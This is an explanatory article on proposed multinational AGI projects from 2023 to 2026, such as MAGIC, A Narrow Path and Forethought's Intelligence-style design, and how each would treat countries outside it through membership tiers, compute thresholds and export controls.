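# How proposals for a joint AGI project treat the countries outside it

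## What a joint AGI project is and how a state can stand outside it

In a joint AGI project, several governments would together sponsor and oversee the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. Some designs aim lower, at frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. No such project was in operation in early December 2026, but researchers and campaign groups have published at least half a dozen designs since 2023. Most would begin with a limited group of states. Every other country would have to join later, agree on terms for coexisting with the project, or oppose it.

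Proposals differ on what counts as AGI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets a high bar by requiring that the system do the work more cheaply than people can, at any level of expertise. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, note that the term has no unified definition, and they base their prohibition on the amount of computation used to train a model. This suits a treaty, which needs a limit that inspectors can check, because computation is easier to measure than intelligence.

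### Training runs, chips and weights

A training run is the computation, lasting months for the largest models, that turns data into a finished model. Its size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) gives a figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, ten thousand times as many as for GPT-2.

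A compute threshold is a limit on that number. A developer needs permission to train a model above it, or may not train one at all. Belfield explains that regulators would rather regulate what a model can do, but they often find that out only once the model exists, so they would settle for limiting compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, when GPT-4 had already used twenty times that much, while Forethought's draft treaty of 2026 sets it at 10²⁷. Any fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues estimated in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that the computing cost of training a model of given performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and part from better algorithms, which let a country reach the same ability with fewer operations and so stay under the limit.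 Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the threshold over the years.

Advanced chips are the specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, used for these runs. Very few firms can make them. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control. Ownership is also concentrated. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%.

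Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. API access lets users run a model over a network without having the weights. The difference is large for a country outside a joint project because, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, an API provider can restrict, degrade or end the service. Ho and colleagues note that outside researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities through an API, but need the weights to study its inner workings.

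### Why the countries outside matter

Several of the designs depend on exclusivity, a rule that only the joint project may train AI above a set level. Forethought wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly, because a developer without close rivals can slow down at a dangerous moment, if only for a few months. If a capable state outside the project trains its own models, the project loses that chance to slow down. The state may not even need to do the research itself, since it could steal the weights of the project's model and develop it further with fewer precautions.

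Outsiders may also hold things that the project needs. Forethought lists threats that other countries could make if the United States went ahead alone. They could threaten to withhold chips or the lithography machines that print them, or to sell these to China instead. They could also threaten to forbid their citizens to work on American projects, to close their markets to American AI or, at the extreme, to launch cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. A chipmaking country left out of a joint project could make much the same threats, which helps explain why Forethought would make four such countries founders. A country with spare electricity could also bargain with it, since Belfield estimates that a leading training run in 2030 might draw 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply.

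A state can also stand outside by refusing to join. A ban on large training runs binds only the states that accept it, so a state that has not signed could host the runs that members forbid. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore expect a ban to work better the more countries take part, including countries that never gain access to the laboratory.

Countries outside the project bear risks they did not choose. Ho and colleagues argue that misuse and accidents cross borders, so a state's own regulation may not protect it even at home. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country that cannot build frontier AI must either buy it from abroad, and depend on a supplier that could copy its data or cut it off, or hold back and fall behind in productivity, science and military strength. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI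 could become a de facto world government, and for that reason proposes large benefits and credible promises on sovereignty for countries that do not take part. That scenario requires an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, while the dependence Abecassis and colleagues describe requires only that current trends continue.

### The positions a state can hold

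"Inside" and "outside" are too coarse for these designs, most of which have, or leave room for, several membership tiers, each with its own votes, access, benefits and duties. Six positions cover the possibilities:

- **Voting founder.** The state negotiates the rules and belongs from the start, often with votes that later members lack.
- **Later member.** The state joins by accession, the process of entering an agreement that others have already made, and takes the rules largely as it finds them.
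- **Member without access to research.** The state keeps the project's rules and shares in its benefits, but its scientists stay out of the most sensitive work. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest this split as a way to have wide membership without losing secrets.
- **Outsider that receives benefits.** The state does not join, but it keeps to set limits and gets something in return. Forethought's term is a non-member "in good standing".
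- **Observer.** The state may attend, read or inspect, and has no vote.
- **Outsider that is cut off.** The state gets no benefits, and members refuse to trade with it in chips or in AI.

Kestria, an invented country, has eight million people, one large data centre and a firm that makes lenses for chipmaking machines. It helps to write the treaty, votes on the board and sends engineers to the shared laboratory, so it is a voting founder. Three years later a new government, elected on the promise of a national AI model, withdraws from the treaty and starts a training run above the threshold. The members stop selling Kestria chips and block its companies from using their models, so it is now an outsider that is cut off.

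The run goes badly. Kestria halts it and lets inspectors confirm that it has stopped, and in return gets API access and a small share of the project's profits. It is now an outsider that receives benefits, but it can do nothing if the board raises the price or withdraws a model its hospitals rely on. A year later the board offers it an observer's seat. Kestria keeps its benefits and now hears of such decisions before they take effect, but still cannot vote on them. When it applies to rejoin, the members admit it but keep its engineers out of the laboratory because they do not trust its security, so it is a member without access to research. After two more years of checks, it gets full access and an ordinary vote as a later member, but it does not regain the founders' special votes, which it had helped to draft.

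Kestria's sharpest fall and first recovery both happened while it was outside the treaty, and both depended on whether it trained a large model. Under some designs, membership would not have protected it either. Hausenloy and colleagues, for example, would apply export controls to signatories that break the rules as well as to states that never signed.

### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

The designs fall into three groups. Global designs open the project to all or nearly all countries. Allied designs start from the United States and its partners. Mid-sized-power designs include neither the United States nor China, and rely on what Abecassis and colleagues call "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent, data and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Besides the works already named, the designs include *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan that Andrea Miotti, who also co-wrote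 MAGIC, wrote with other colleagues.

| Date | Proposal | Authors | Group | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Frontier AI Collaborative | Ho and colleagues | Global | A public-private partnership to acquire or develop advanced AI and spread access to it |
| October 2023 | MAGIC | Hausenloy and colleagues | Global | The only facility in the world with permission to build advanced AI |
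| October 2024 | A Narrow Path | Miotti and co-authors | Global | A shared laboratory under a worldwide prohibition |
| September 2024, posted July 2025 | US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership | Belfield | Allied | A very large project of the United States, its allies and companies |
| November 2025 | Multinational frontier AI partnership | Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized powers | Pooled chips, talent and data, to escape reliance on American or Chinese AI |
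| January 2026 | Intelsat for AGI | Forethought | Allied | A US-led project that sells shares to later members and pays outsiders that keep its limits |

The groups overlap. Forethought's design starts with the United States and eight allies but invites other countries, including China, to join later. The Frontier AI Collaborative is a borderline case of a joint AGI project, since it might only buy and distribute models that companies had built.

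Most of the designs lean on an older organisation:

- **CERN**, the European particle-physics laboratory, runs machines for which its member states pay jointly.
- **Intelsat** was the international organisation, led by the United States, that set up and owned the first global satellite communications network.
- **Airbus** is the aircraft maker that European countries created by joining their national industries.
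- **The F-35 programme**, or Joint Strike Fighter, is a US-led project to build a combat aircraft, in which allies paid in at different levels.

An author's choice of institutional model largely reflects what they expect AGI to be. Forethought prefers Intelsat to the more usual comparisons, CERN and the wartime Manhattan Project, because it expects people to use AGI mainly for commerce and only secondarily for science or war. A commercial system has customers and profits, so it has something to share with countries that stay out. Abecassis and colleagues draw on CERN, Airbus and Intelsat, but they concede that there is no direct precedent for building frontier AI multinationally and that a project based on the old models would need to move much faster.

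### Does any such project exist?

The closest thing to a joint AGI project is the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), which has yet to open. The Élysée announced it as a public-private venture for "sovereign AI research" in a press release of 2 December, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory of seven European countries, with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory will work on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. It has initial funding of more than €1 billion and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, the same article reports.

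If the governments do oversee it, EFAI will be a joint project to build frontier AI, and it most resembles the mid-sized-power designs. Its budget is small for that purpose. The private pledges average €160 million a year, whereas Abecassis and colleagues project that a single leading training run in 2027 will cost $2.8 billion and the leading cluster of chips $10.8 billion. The public computing time will narrow that gap.

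Other governments have moved towards common rules or shared use, which is different from building AI together. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). In October, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to use "Super Intelligence" in science and to widen researchers' access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). The global designs most need the consent of the United States and China. They have the poorest prospects for now, if the title of a July briefing, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), is a fair guide to relations between the two countries.

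### Five questions for every proposal

The authors leave a great deal open. Forethought calls its own specifics almost certainly wrong, Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, and Abecassis and colleagues leave it to the founding members whether to license their models, release them openly or run them centrally. A design may therefore be exact about its founders and nearly silent about everyone else. Five questions make the gaps visible:

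1. **Who is invited?** A text may name countries, set a test that any country can try to pass, or promise an open door without saying when it opens.
2. **On what terms?** The price of entry can be money, chips or staff, and it often includes giving up large training runs at home.
3. **Who decides?** Votes may go by country or by money invested. It also matters who rules on an outsider's conduct; in Forethought's draft treaty, the members vote on whether a non-member is in good standing.
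4. **What do outsiders get?** The offers range from API access to a share of the profits, and some of them are easier to take back than others.
5. **What do outsiders lose?** Some losses are penalties, such as a ban on buying chips. Others follow with no decision against anyone, as when a country's firms have to compete with foreign rivals that use better models.

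## The Frontier AI Collaborative of 2023: access in return for accepting rules

The Frontier AI Collaborative is one of four international institutions that Ho and colleagues outlined in July 2023. It would be a public-private partnership to obtain advanced AI and spread access to it. They suggested relying on industry because frontier models are expensive to build. For example, the Collaborative could contract for access to existing models or fund companies to make suitable ones.

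Of the other three institutions, the Commission on Frontier AI would seek expert agreement on the technology's opportunities and risks. The AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to make AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse. The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The Collaborative could offer its AI as a reward to countries that accept these standards.

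Ho and colleagues saw two possible purposes for the Collaborative, development aid and bargaining over rules, and did not choose between them. Which countries end up outside it depends heavily on the purpose.

### AI as development aid

Ho and colleagues give several reasons why companies may serve poorer societies badly. A model may handle local languages poorly, reflect the wrong values, or cost too much. Companies that want to protect their secrets may also refuse to give local developers the deep access they would need to adapt a model to a new use.

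The Collaborative would pool money from its member states and from development programmes, obtain suitable AI and offer it at a fair price. One model for this is Gavi, an international alliance that supports vaccination in low-income countries. Gavi funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies, including advance commitments to buy a vaccine once someone has developed it. The Collaborative might similarly promise to buy a medical AI system in a language whose speakers include too few paying customers to interest a company.

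An aid programme has no obvious reason to exclude poor countries. Ho and colleagues refer to both "member countries" and "beneficiary governments" but do not make clear whether a country must join to receive help. If it need not, the Collaborative would help some countries that have no vote in it, much like the outsiders that receive benefits under later designs.

Even with full access, a country could gain little. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), a summary for Google DeepMind, lists poor internet service and shortages of computing power and trained people among the obstacles. Ho and colleagues therefore expect that the Collaborative would have to pay for education and infrastructure and help local businesses use AI. They think this would take substantial resources and are unsure whether the Collaborative would be an effective way to promote development at all.

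### Membership as a reward

Ho and colleagues describe the bargaining purpose as more speculative. Countries would get membership and access to safe technology if they took part in a governance regime, meaning a set of shared rules and the means to apply them. For example, a country might agree to stricter regulation of AI or to limits on military AI.

The proposal compares the Collaborative to two nuclear institutions. One is the fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a reserve of reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply fails. A country that can count on the reserve has less reason to build an enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. The other is the Atomic Development Authority, an international body that was proposed after the Second World War to control nuclear technology but was never created.

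A neutral coalition with strong AI might also ease a race between states, because falling behind a rival would harm a member less. The Collaborative could also use its systems for protection, by fixing security flaws in critical infrastructure, detecting disinformation campaigns or checking whether countries comply with AI rules. Ho and colleagues think such protection would be especially useful if training costs fell so sharply that many actors could build dangerous models. Outsiders would get some of the protection, since a fix to widely used software helps everyone who installs it.

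Access to the models themselves can reward countries for joining only if outsiders lack it. If the Collaborative gave every poor country its best models as aid, it would have little left to offer those countries in exchange for accepting rules. If it withheld the models, some of the people it was meant to help would go without them because their governments had refused to sign, or lacked the staff to carry out what they had signed.

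### Who would be kept out

For either purpose, the Collaborative would have to distribute powerful AI widely, and Ho and colleagues worry that this would spread the dangers along with the benefits. Advanced AI may be dual-use, meaning usable for both peaceful and harmful ends. It may also be easy to copy. Users of a widely available model can train an imitation on its answers, and thieves may be able to steal the weights during deployment.

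Protective systems make the problem worse. The authors expect them to carry an exceptional risk of misuse, because developers would build them from highly capable general-purpose models. For example, a model that can find and repair flaws in a power grid's software can probably also find flaws for an attacker.

Ho and colleagues write that the Collaborative would need a clear mandate, strong security and restrictions on moving its model weights, and that its members would have to understand how these controls might limit what they receive. They add that it may be necessary to exclude states that are likely to want to use AI in "non-peaceful ways", or else to require states to take part in a governance regime before joining.

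A government can meet a precondition by passing a law or admitting inspectors, but disproving a forecast about what it will want to do is much harder. The two rules are joined by "or", which leaves open whether members who distrusted a state's aims could reject it even after it had accepted every obligation.

The exclusion rule also lacks a test for which uses of AI are non-peaceful. Suppose Kestria, the invented country with the lens-making firm, applies to join while using AI to guide its air-defence missiles and to look for weaknesses in a neighbour's computer networks. The missiles are weapons, but they are defensive. The search for weaknesses could be ordinary espionage or preparation for an attack. If any military use counted as non-peaceful, the rule would also exclude the United States, whose companies would be obvious suppliers of the Collaborative's models. If only aggressive use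 counted, somebody would have to judge which uses were aggressive.

Ho and colleagues do not say who would make that judgement. A vote of the countries that pay would give rich members a veto over their rivals, while a panel of experts would have less political weight behind an unpopular decision. The proposal also does not explain how a country could regain access. Kestria would not know whether it could appeal, what evidence would help its case, or whether closing its military programme would be enough. These omissions matter most for large military powers such as China.

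It would be unfair to read a hidden policy into these gaps, because the Collaborative takes up a small part of a survey of institutions, and Ho and colleagues say they are not arguing that their grouping is the most promising one. They conclude that the Collaborative may be a viable way to spread the benefits of AI, but they question whether it could compete with other development programmes as a way to help underserved communities. They also find it unclear whether it would be a viable home for controlled technology, because it would have to pursue AI powerful enough to affect international stability while keeping dangerous systems from spreading.

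### Clubs and latecomers

Ho and colleagues warn most clearly about leaving countries outside when they discuss the Governance Organization. They think its rules may need to cover every country, particularly those whose companies lead in AI. They also expect that aligned countries may prefer to form a club, which can make decisions more easily but may then find it harder to enlist other countries. They accept this risk in some cases because a small group may have to deal with urgent dangers first.

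The warning also applies to the Collaborative, although the authors do not make that connection. A country joining late would have to accept rules that others had written, perhaps to suit their own companies, before it received any AI. It might still agree if the technology were good enough.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, is one precedent for a club whose rules spread beyond its members. Ho and colleagues note that many states adopt these standards without being full members because they see doing so as in their own interest. Part of their motive is fear of being named on the FATF's published "black" and "grey" lists of countries with weak controls. If a joint AGI project succeeded in the same way, states outside it would follow its rules without having a vote on them.

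### What the authors proposed next

Robert Trager, Allison Carnegie and Lewis Ho, who all worked on the July paper, soon put forward a plan with a more definite test. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries. To be certified, a country would need the agreed standards in its law and the ability to enforce them reliably. One possible standard is a licence requirement for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the same threshold above which Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a ban two months later.

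The IAIO would decide which countries to certify, and its board would include states with and without frontier AI industries, technical experts and civil society. Certified countries could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries advanced chips. Civil aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees air safety, and the American regulator can bar the airlines of a country that falls short.

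A handful of states could start the scheme. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, expect the founders' trade rules to push other countries to join. The rules could also be largely self-enforcing if a country had to impose the trade bans to keep its own certificate. Member countries would then punish outsiders by default and would have to make a political effort to spare one. But if one large market left, that could lead others to drop their bans.

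Certification also lets a country get in, or back in, by fixing its laws and passing. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO monitor companies for governments that cannot afford their own regulator. They point to the Kyrgyz Republic, where a 2016 aviation audit identified a serious safety concern. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave training on site, other countries donated courses, and the concern was resolved.

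Yet the IAIO would not settle what counts as non-peaceful, and it would cover only civilian AI, so a country could be certified while building AI weapons. A certified country could also be refused chips, because Trager and colleagues expect exporters to keep weighing other factors. The plan also describes penalties in much more detail than rewards. The authors want safe AI to be shared widely, but they leave open whether the IAIO or a separate organisation should do this.

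They share the earlier concern about clubs, which they think would be quick to set up but would weaken legitimacy and compliance elsewhere. But they see a use for a small group as a fallback, because countries may be readier to agree to a broad deal if they know the others can go ahead without them.

Miles Brundage, another author of the July paper, returned to the idea of a shared project in December 2024, after leaving OpenAI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a "CERN for AI" that would begin as a small coalition, ideally led by the United States, and that he hopes would eventually include every country. Developing countries might fear being shut out, so drawing them in would require a serious commitment to share the benefits.

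Brundage addresses the danger of sharing AI by leaving it until last and offering different levels of access. The coalition would first build secure chips and data centres, then work on safety, and only then pool its efforts to make AI much more capable. After that, it could offer limited remote access to its best system and freer access to weaker versions. It might also place some models in secure data centres abroad and release the weights of others publicly. A country that the members only partly trusted could then get some access, whereas the Collaborative might exclude it and leave it with none.

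The sketch has no test of peaceful intent. Brundage calls military use one of the hardest questions and considers letting the project do defensive military work. A country that stayed out in the early years might not break any law by building frontier AI, but the members would monitor it through surveillance and espionage. He also worries that a member with a secret AI project could use its vote to slow the coalition while it caught up.

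Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and an author of the July paper, has since backed a narrower partnership. In a blueprint for mid-sized powers, he, Abecassis and colleagues promise members guaranteed, cheap access and a stronger position relative to countries that do not take part. Countries could be involved at levels ranging from founding member to research partner, but they do not say what a research partner would receive. They argue that a group of countries would find it harder than a single state to withhold its technology from others, because the members' interests would differ. An outsider's access would then depend on whether any member was friendly to it.

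## MAGIC and A Narrow Path: one shared project under a worldwide ban

Ho and colleagues wanted to spread powerful AI among the Collaborative's members. Three months later, in October 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed keeping the most advanced AI in one guarded laboratory and banning its development everywhere else. Their Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would work only if nearly every country gave up large training runs, including countries whose scientists would never work at the laboratory.

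### How the laboratory depends on the ban

Hausenloy and colleagues think it is too late to test a model once a company has built it. A system might gain dangerous abilities during training, so somebody must be able to stop a run in progress. They believe only a central facility allows such close control. Members would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP on their territory, and MAGIC alone could exceed the limit. They also suggest a lower threshold, above which national authorities would audit runs without banning them. Companies could still build narrow systems for jobs such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud.

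Each government would enforce the limit through its cloud-computing providers. Almost all AI companies work with such providers, which already routinely track the size of training runs. Members would check one another's enforcement. In the longer term, they would also have to track advanced AI chips, for example through a directory, because in 2023 most companies could buy them and nobody tracked them afterwards.

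MAGIC's researchers would first try to build models about as capable as GPT-4 using designs they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger models only if that succeeded. The authors admit that they have little evidence for such designs and that designs developed with less caution would win in open competition. A single capable country outside the ban could therefore overtake the laboratory with cheaper and more dangerous methods, forcing MAGIC's members to choose between caution and keeping up.

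### Joining the ban and joining the research

In principle, any country could join MAGIC. A few powerful states (the paper suggests the United States and China) could start the project with a coalition of supporters, but they would have to commit early and credibly to letting all other nations take part. Hausenloy and colleagues want wide membership because it would be fairer and would make the ban more effective. They argue that developing countries have little power over foreign technology companies and may suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI. Membership would give these countries some influence over how the technology develops.

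The paper does not specify how much influence each country would have. It sets no voting rule, scale of contributions or deadline for answering later applicants. The founders would presumably settle these points in the treaty, and a country that joined later might enter freely but be unable to change anything.

The authors acknowledge that openness also conflicts with security. They propose to ease the conflict through "broad participation in the moratorium, but narrow participation in the most advanced research". Every signatory would give up large training runs, but only some would have people in the laboratory. The authors expect the others to join anyway, for the economic benefits and for a safer world.

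To choose the researchers, MAGIC would consider:

- the expertise that the work requires
- conflicts of interest
- security checks
- international representation, as far as possible

These criteria apply to individual scientists, so no rule bars a whole country. In practice, checks for conflicts of interest and security risks could still exclude scientists largely by nationality. If the other members suspected a government of running a secret AI programme, they might well reject every scientist it put forward. Representation is the only criterion that has a qualification, and security would probably take priority when the two conflicted.

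Suppose Kestria, the invented country of eight million, signs the treaty and proposes five engineers. All five are rejected because three lack the expertise, one has shares in an AI company and one used to work for the defence ministry. Kestria has given up its own large training runs and has nobody inside the only laboratory that may conduct them. The founders have not broken their promise, which was only that Kestria could take part in MAGIC and did not cover the research.

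Even countries with scientists at MAGIC would not see all of its research. Staff would work in separate compartments, and MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them with outside researchers, including those in member countries. The reason for this caution is that MAGIC might discover how to get a large model's abilities from a much smaller one, and anyone who applied the same method to the largest existing models could make them far more powerful.

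Scientists would also sign agreements not to work on similar AI projects after they left. This could hurt small countries, because their best specialists might come home unable to work in their field.

Two variations in the paper would reduce the division between the tiers. MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would let more countries host one but make secrets harder to keep. It could also run a "compute bank", a central supply of computing power that researchers elsewhere could use remotely while MAGIC monitored their use.

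All signatories would share in the benefits, whether or not they had access to the research. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first products to be scientific discoveries from narrow AI, such as new medical treatments, which MAGIC could give to one more country at almost no cost. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose systems, members would need a way to divide much larger economic gains. Hausenloy and colleagues say only that the division should be equitable.

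### What happens to states that never sign

The paper describes penalties and no benefits for a country that refuses to join. Members would stop selling it AI chips, their designs and the equipment for making them. Its companies also could not rent a member's data centre for a large training run, because the limit covers every run on a member's territory, whoever pays for it.

Hausenloy and colleagues call the moratorium global, but a treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codified this rule in 1969. The members could only try to persuade a state outside the treaty to sign, or try to deprive it of the means to train large models.

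The second course would be hard at the suggested threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and developers might achieve 40% of that in training. At that rate, a thousand chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days. An outsider that already owned that many could pass it within a month of refusing to sign, and export controls would not stop it. The same chips would need about 79 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in Forethought's later draft treaty.

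A low threshold covers more models, but it also lets an outsider exceed it with few enough chips to hide or smuggle. Lowering the threshold later would make this problem worse. Export controls would do more against the largest projects, which need tens of thousands of chips and regular replacements. The authors cite a 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, and perhaps only 30, could gather enough computing power for a leading model. They expected this number to rise as chips became cheaper and investment grew.

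The controls also depend on which countries join. If all the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines joined, most outsiders would have nowhere else to buy them, but a producer that stayed out could supply itself and sell to other outsiders. The paper concedes that controlling the supply chain would become harder in the long run and would take a coalition.

The rewards for joining have a weakness too, because countries could get some of them without signing. A safer world would benefit every country. Scientific discoveries would spread almost as easily, and MAGIC would find it hard to keep a new cancer treatment from outsiders once its members' hospitals were using it. A government might reasonably decide to stay out and let others accept the ban's restrictions. MAGIC could more easily withhold shares in the profits of general-purpose AI, but those profits depend on a safe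 system that nobody yet knows how to build.

Hausenloy and colleagues are encouraged by the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually ratified it. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, so it is a fair precedent for MAGIC's export controls. However, manufacturers had a safer substitute for the chemicals. Countries that accept MAGIC's ban would give up a technology before anyone has a safe replacement, which MAGIC is supposed to invent.

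The paper sets political feasibility aside but sketches how the project could begin. The United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development would each impose a moratorium at home, then turn these bans into a treaty, and finally create MAGIC. Most of the world would then first encounter the project as rules that a handful of governments had already adopted.

### From the proposal to a treaty text

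Two further documents appeared in late 2023. The first, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), gave MAGIC more power over national governments. MAGIC itself would implement the limit on computing power, and below that limit it would either regulate the riskier training runs or certify a national regulator to do so. It would also maintain a "kill switch", meaning arrangements to detect an emergency, raise the alarm and quickly halt a training run or withdraw a model from use.

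MAGIC is also supposed to prevent other actors from illegally developing advanced AI, which raises the question of how the kill switch would apply in countries that haven't joined. Regulators in a member country could order a company to stop a training run, but in a country that had never signed, the run would be legal and MAGIC would have nobody to give the order to. The document refers to "world leaders" taking such decisions without specifying which ones.

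The second document, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is a complete draft treaty in legal language. Any state could sign before the treaty entered into force or accede afterwards, and no party would have special voting rights. A state that acceded would be bound by the same terms 30 days after depositing its papers. A party could withdraw with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

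The treaty would enter into force 60 days after two states had ratified it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), one of the draft's models, required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states. Requiring only two ratifications allows a quick start, but two countries with no large data centres could then bring a global cap into force while every leading developer remained outside the treaty.

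The draft has no article on non-parties and no export controls against them. It would still affect them because its members must prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above the threshold. If an outsider trained a model above the threshold, no company or army in a member country could legally use it, so the outsider would lose those markets.

Parties would also have to report suspected dangerous AI projects to the United Nations Security Council. The Council can impose binding measures on states that have not signed the treaty, so this is the closest the draft comes to extending the ban to everyone. But the draft does not specify what the Council should do with a report, and each of the five permanent members could veto action against itself or an ally.

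Miotti's draft is more generous to outsiders than the MAGIC paper in how it shares benefits. The MAGIC paper would distribute them among signatories, whereas the draft commits its parties to work for their distribution "globally", with no condition of membership. A country that stayed out would therefore lose little and could still hope for the benefits, which gives it less reason to sign.

The draft treaty also postpones creating the laboratory. Parties would only promise to negotiate in good faith over an international agency, which would enforce the treaty and study how to control powerful AI. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build and use human-level AI safely. Countries outside the treaty would have no part in that decision, although it would affect them too.

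Other designs from this period would limit the shared laboratory too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares MAGIC with a treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge. Under that treaty, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train AI above 10²³ FLOP, and no one, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A second plan, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, would set the upper limit at "unacceptable" risk until adequate methods of control existed.

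With such a ceiling, outsiders would know that the members could not use their monopoly to build a system far beyond anyone else's, at least while the ceiling held. MAGIC has no fixed ceiling, only a duty to prove each step safe, and outsiders would have to trust the members' judgement of the proof.

### A Narrow Path: prohibition first, construction later

Bilge and Miotti then worked together. With Dave Kasten and James Newport, they wrote *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI promotes. The plan aims to prevent human extinction from AI for at least 20 years, and it has three phases:

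- **Phase 0, Safety.** Countries immediately adopt laws and create institutions that should stop anyone from developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, for 20 years.
- **Phase 1, Stability.** International institutions keep these controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or secret development by governments and others.
- **Phase 2, Flourishing.** Researchers develop the science for powerful AI that stays under human control, including ways to measure intelligence and to design systems that are safe from the start.

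The shared research project, called GUARD, belongs to the second of these stages, after countries have acted at home. This is the largest change from MAGIC, which called for an immediate ban and presented the laboratory as its centrepiece. In *A Narrow Path*, the prohibition comes first and serves its own purpose, even if the joint project takes years to produce anything.

*A Narrow Path* also prohibits more than MAGIC does. MAGIC's moratorium depends only on the amount of computation used in training. *A Narrow Path* would license models by size too, but it would also forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems. In the discussion under the announcement, its authors explained that this rule covers only systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, not code written by people. A reader objected that nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, comes from optimisation. If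 the reader is right, a country would give up more by signing than it would under MAGIC, and a country that stayed out and allowed such work would gain a larger advantage.

A Narrow Path, the newer plan, takes rivalry between states more seriously and makes stability under geopolitical pressure the purpose of a whole phase. It calls for countries to coordinate their response and warns of the dangers of one country imposing a response on the rest. This suggests that other states' consent matters to the plan's success. However, the published summary gives only the plan's aims. It does not specify who may sign, what signatories gain or how they would treat countries that refuse.

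In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson T (2025) examined each of the plan's six policies and concluded that states would need more encouragement to sign the treaty and that the licensing rules were inequitable. Another critic doubts that the plan's independent regulators could work in China.

The 20-year delay probably adds to the difficulty. MAGIC could at least attract governments with a share in the world's only AGI laboratory. Under *A Narrow Path*, members would go two decades without superintelligence, so a country that stayed out would miss less during that time. It would also have less reason to fear the members, because the same ban would apply to them.

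In a comment under the announcement, a reader proposed that GUARD raise money as companies do, by selling shares and API subscriptions. The reader wanted to win over the AI industry, but GUARD could also sell them to governments outside the treaty. Those governments could then become customers or shareholders without accepting the ban, unless GUARD made the ban a condition of sale.

### MIRI's halt, and pressure on those who refuse

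The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, goes further and proposes a ban with no joint laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues, would have a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous AI development while people kept today's safe applications. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), would allow only parties to own and operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Countries that refused to join could therefore not get chips that members could use to run existing models. *Article I* would also require each party to "assist, or not impede,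 reasonable measures" to prevent superintelligence in non-party states. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), this does not oblige every signatory to enforce the ban on outsiders, so a cautious member could stand aside while others acted. The measures could include sanctions and restrictions on assets. If these failed, the agreement would recognise a right to conduct narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

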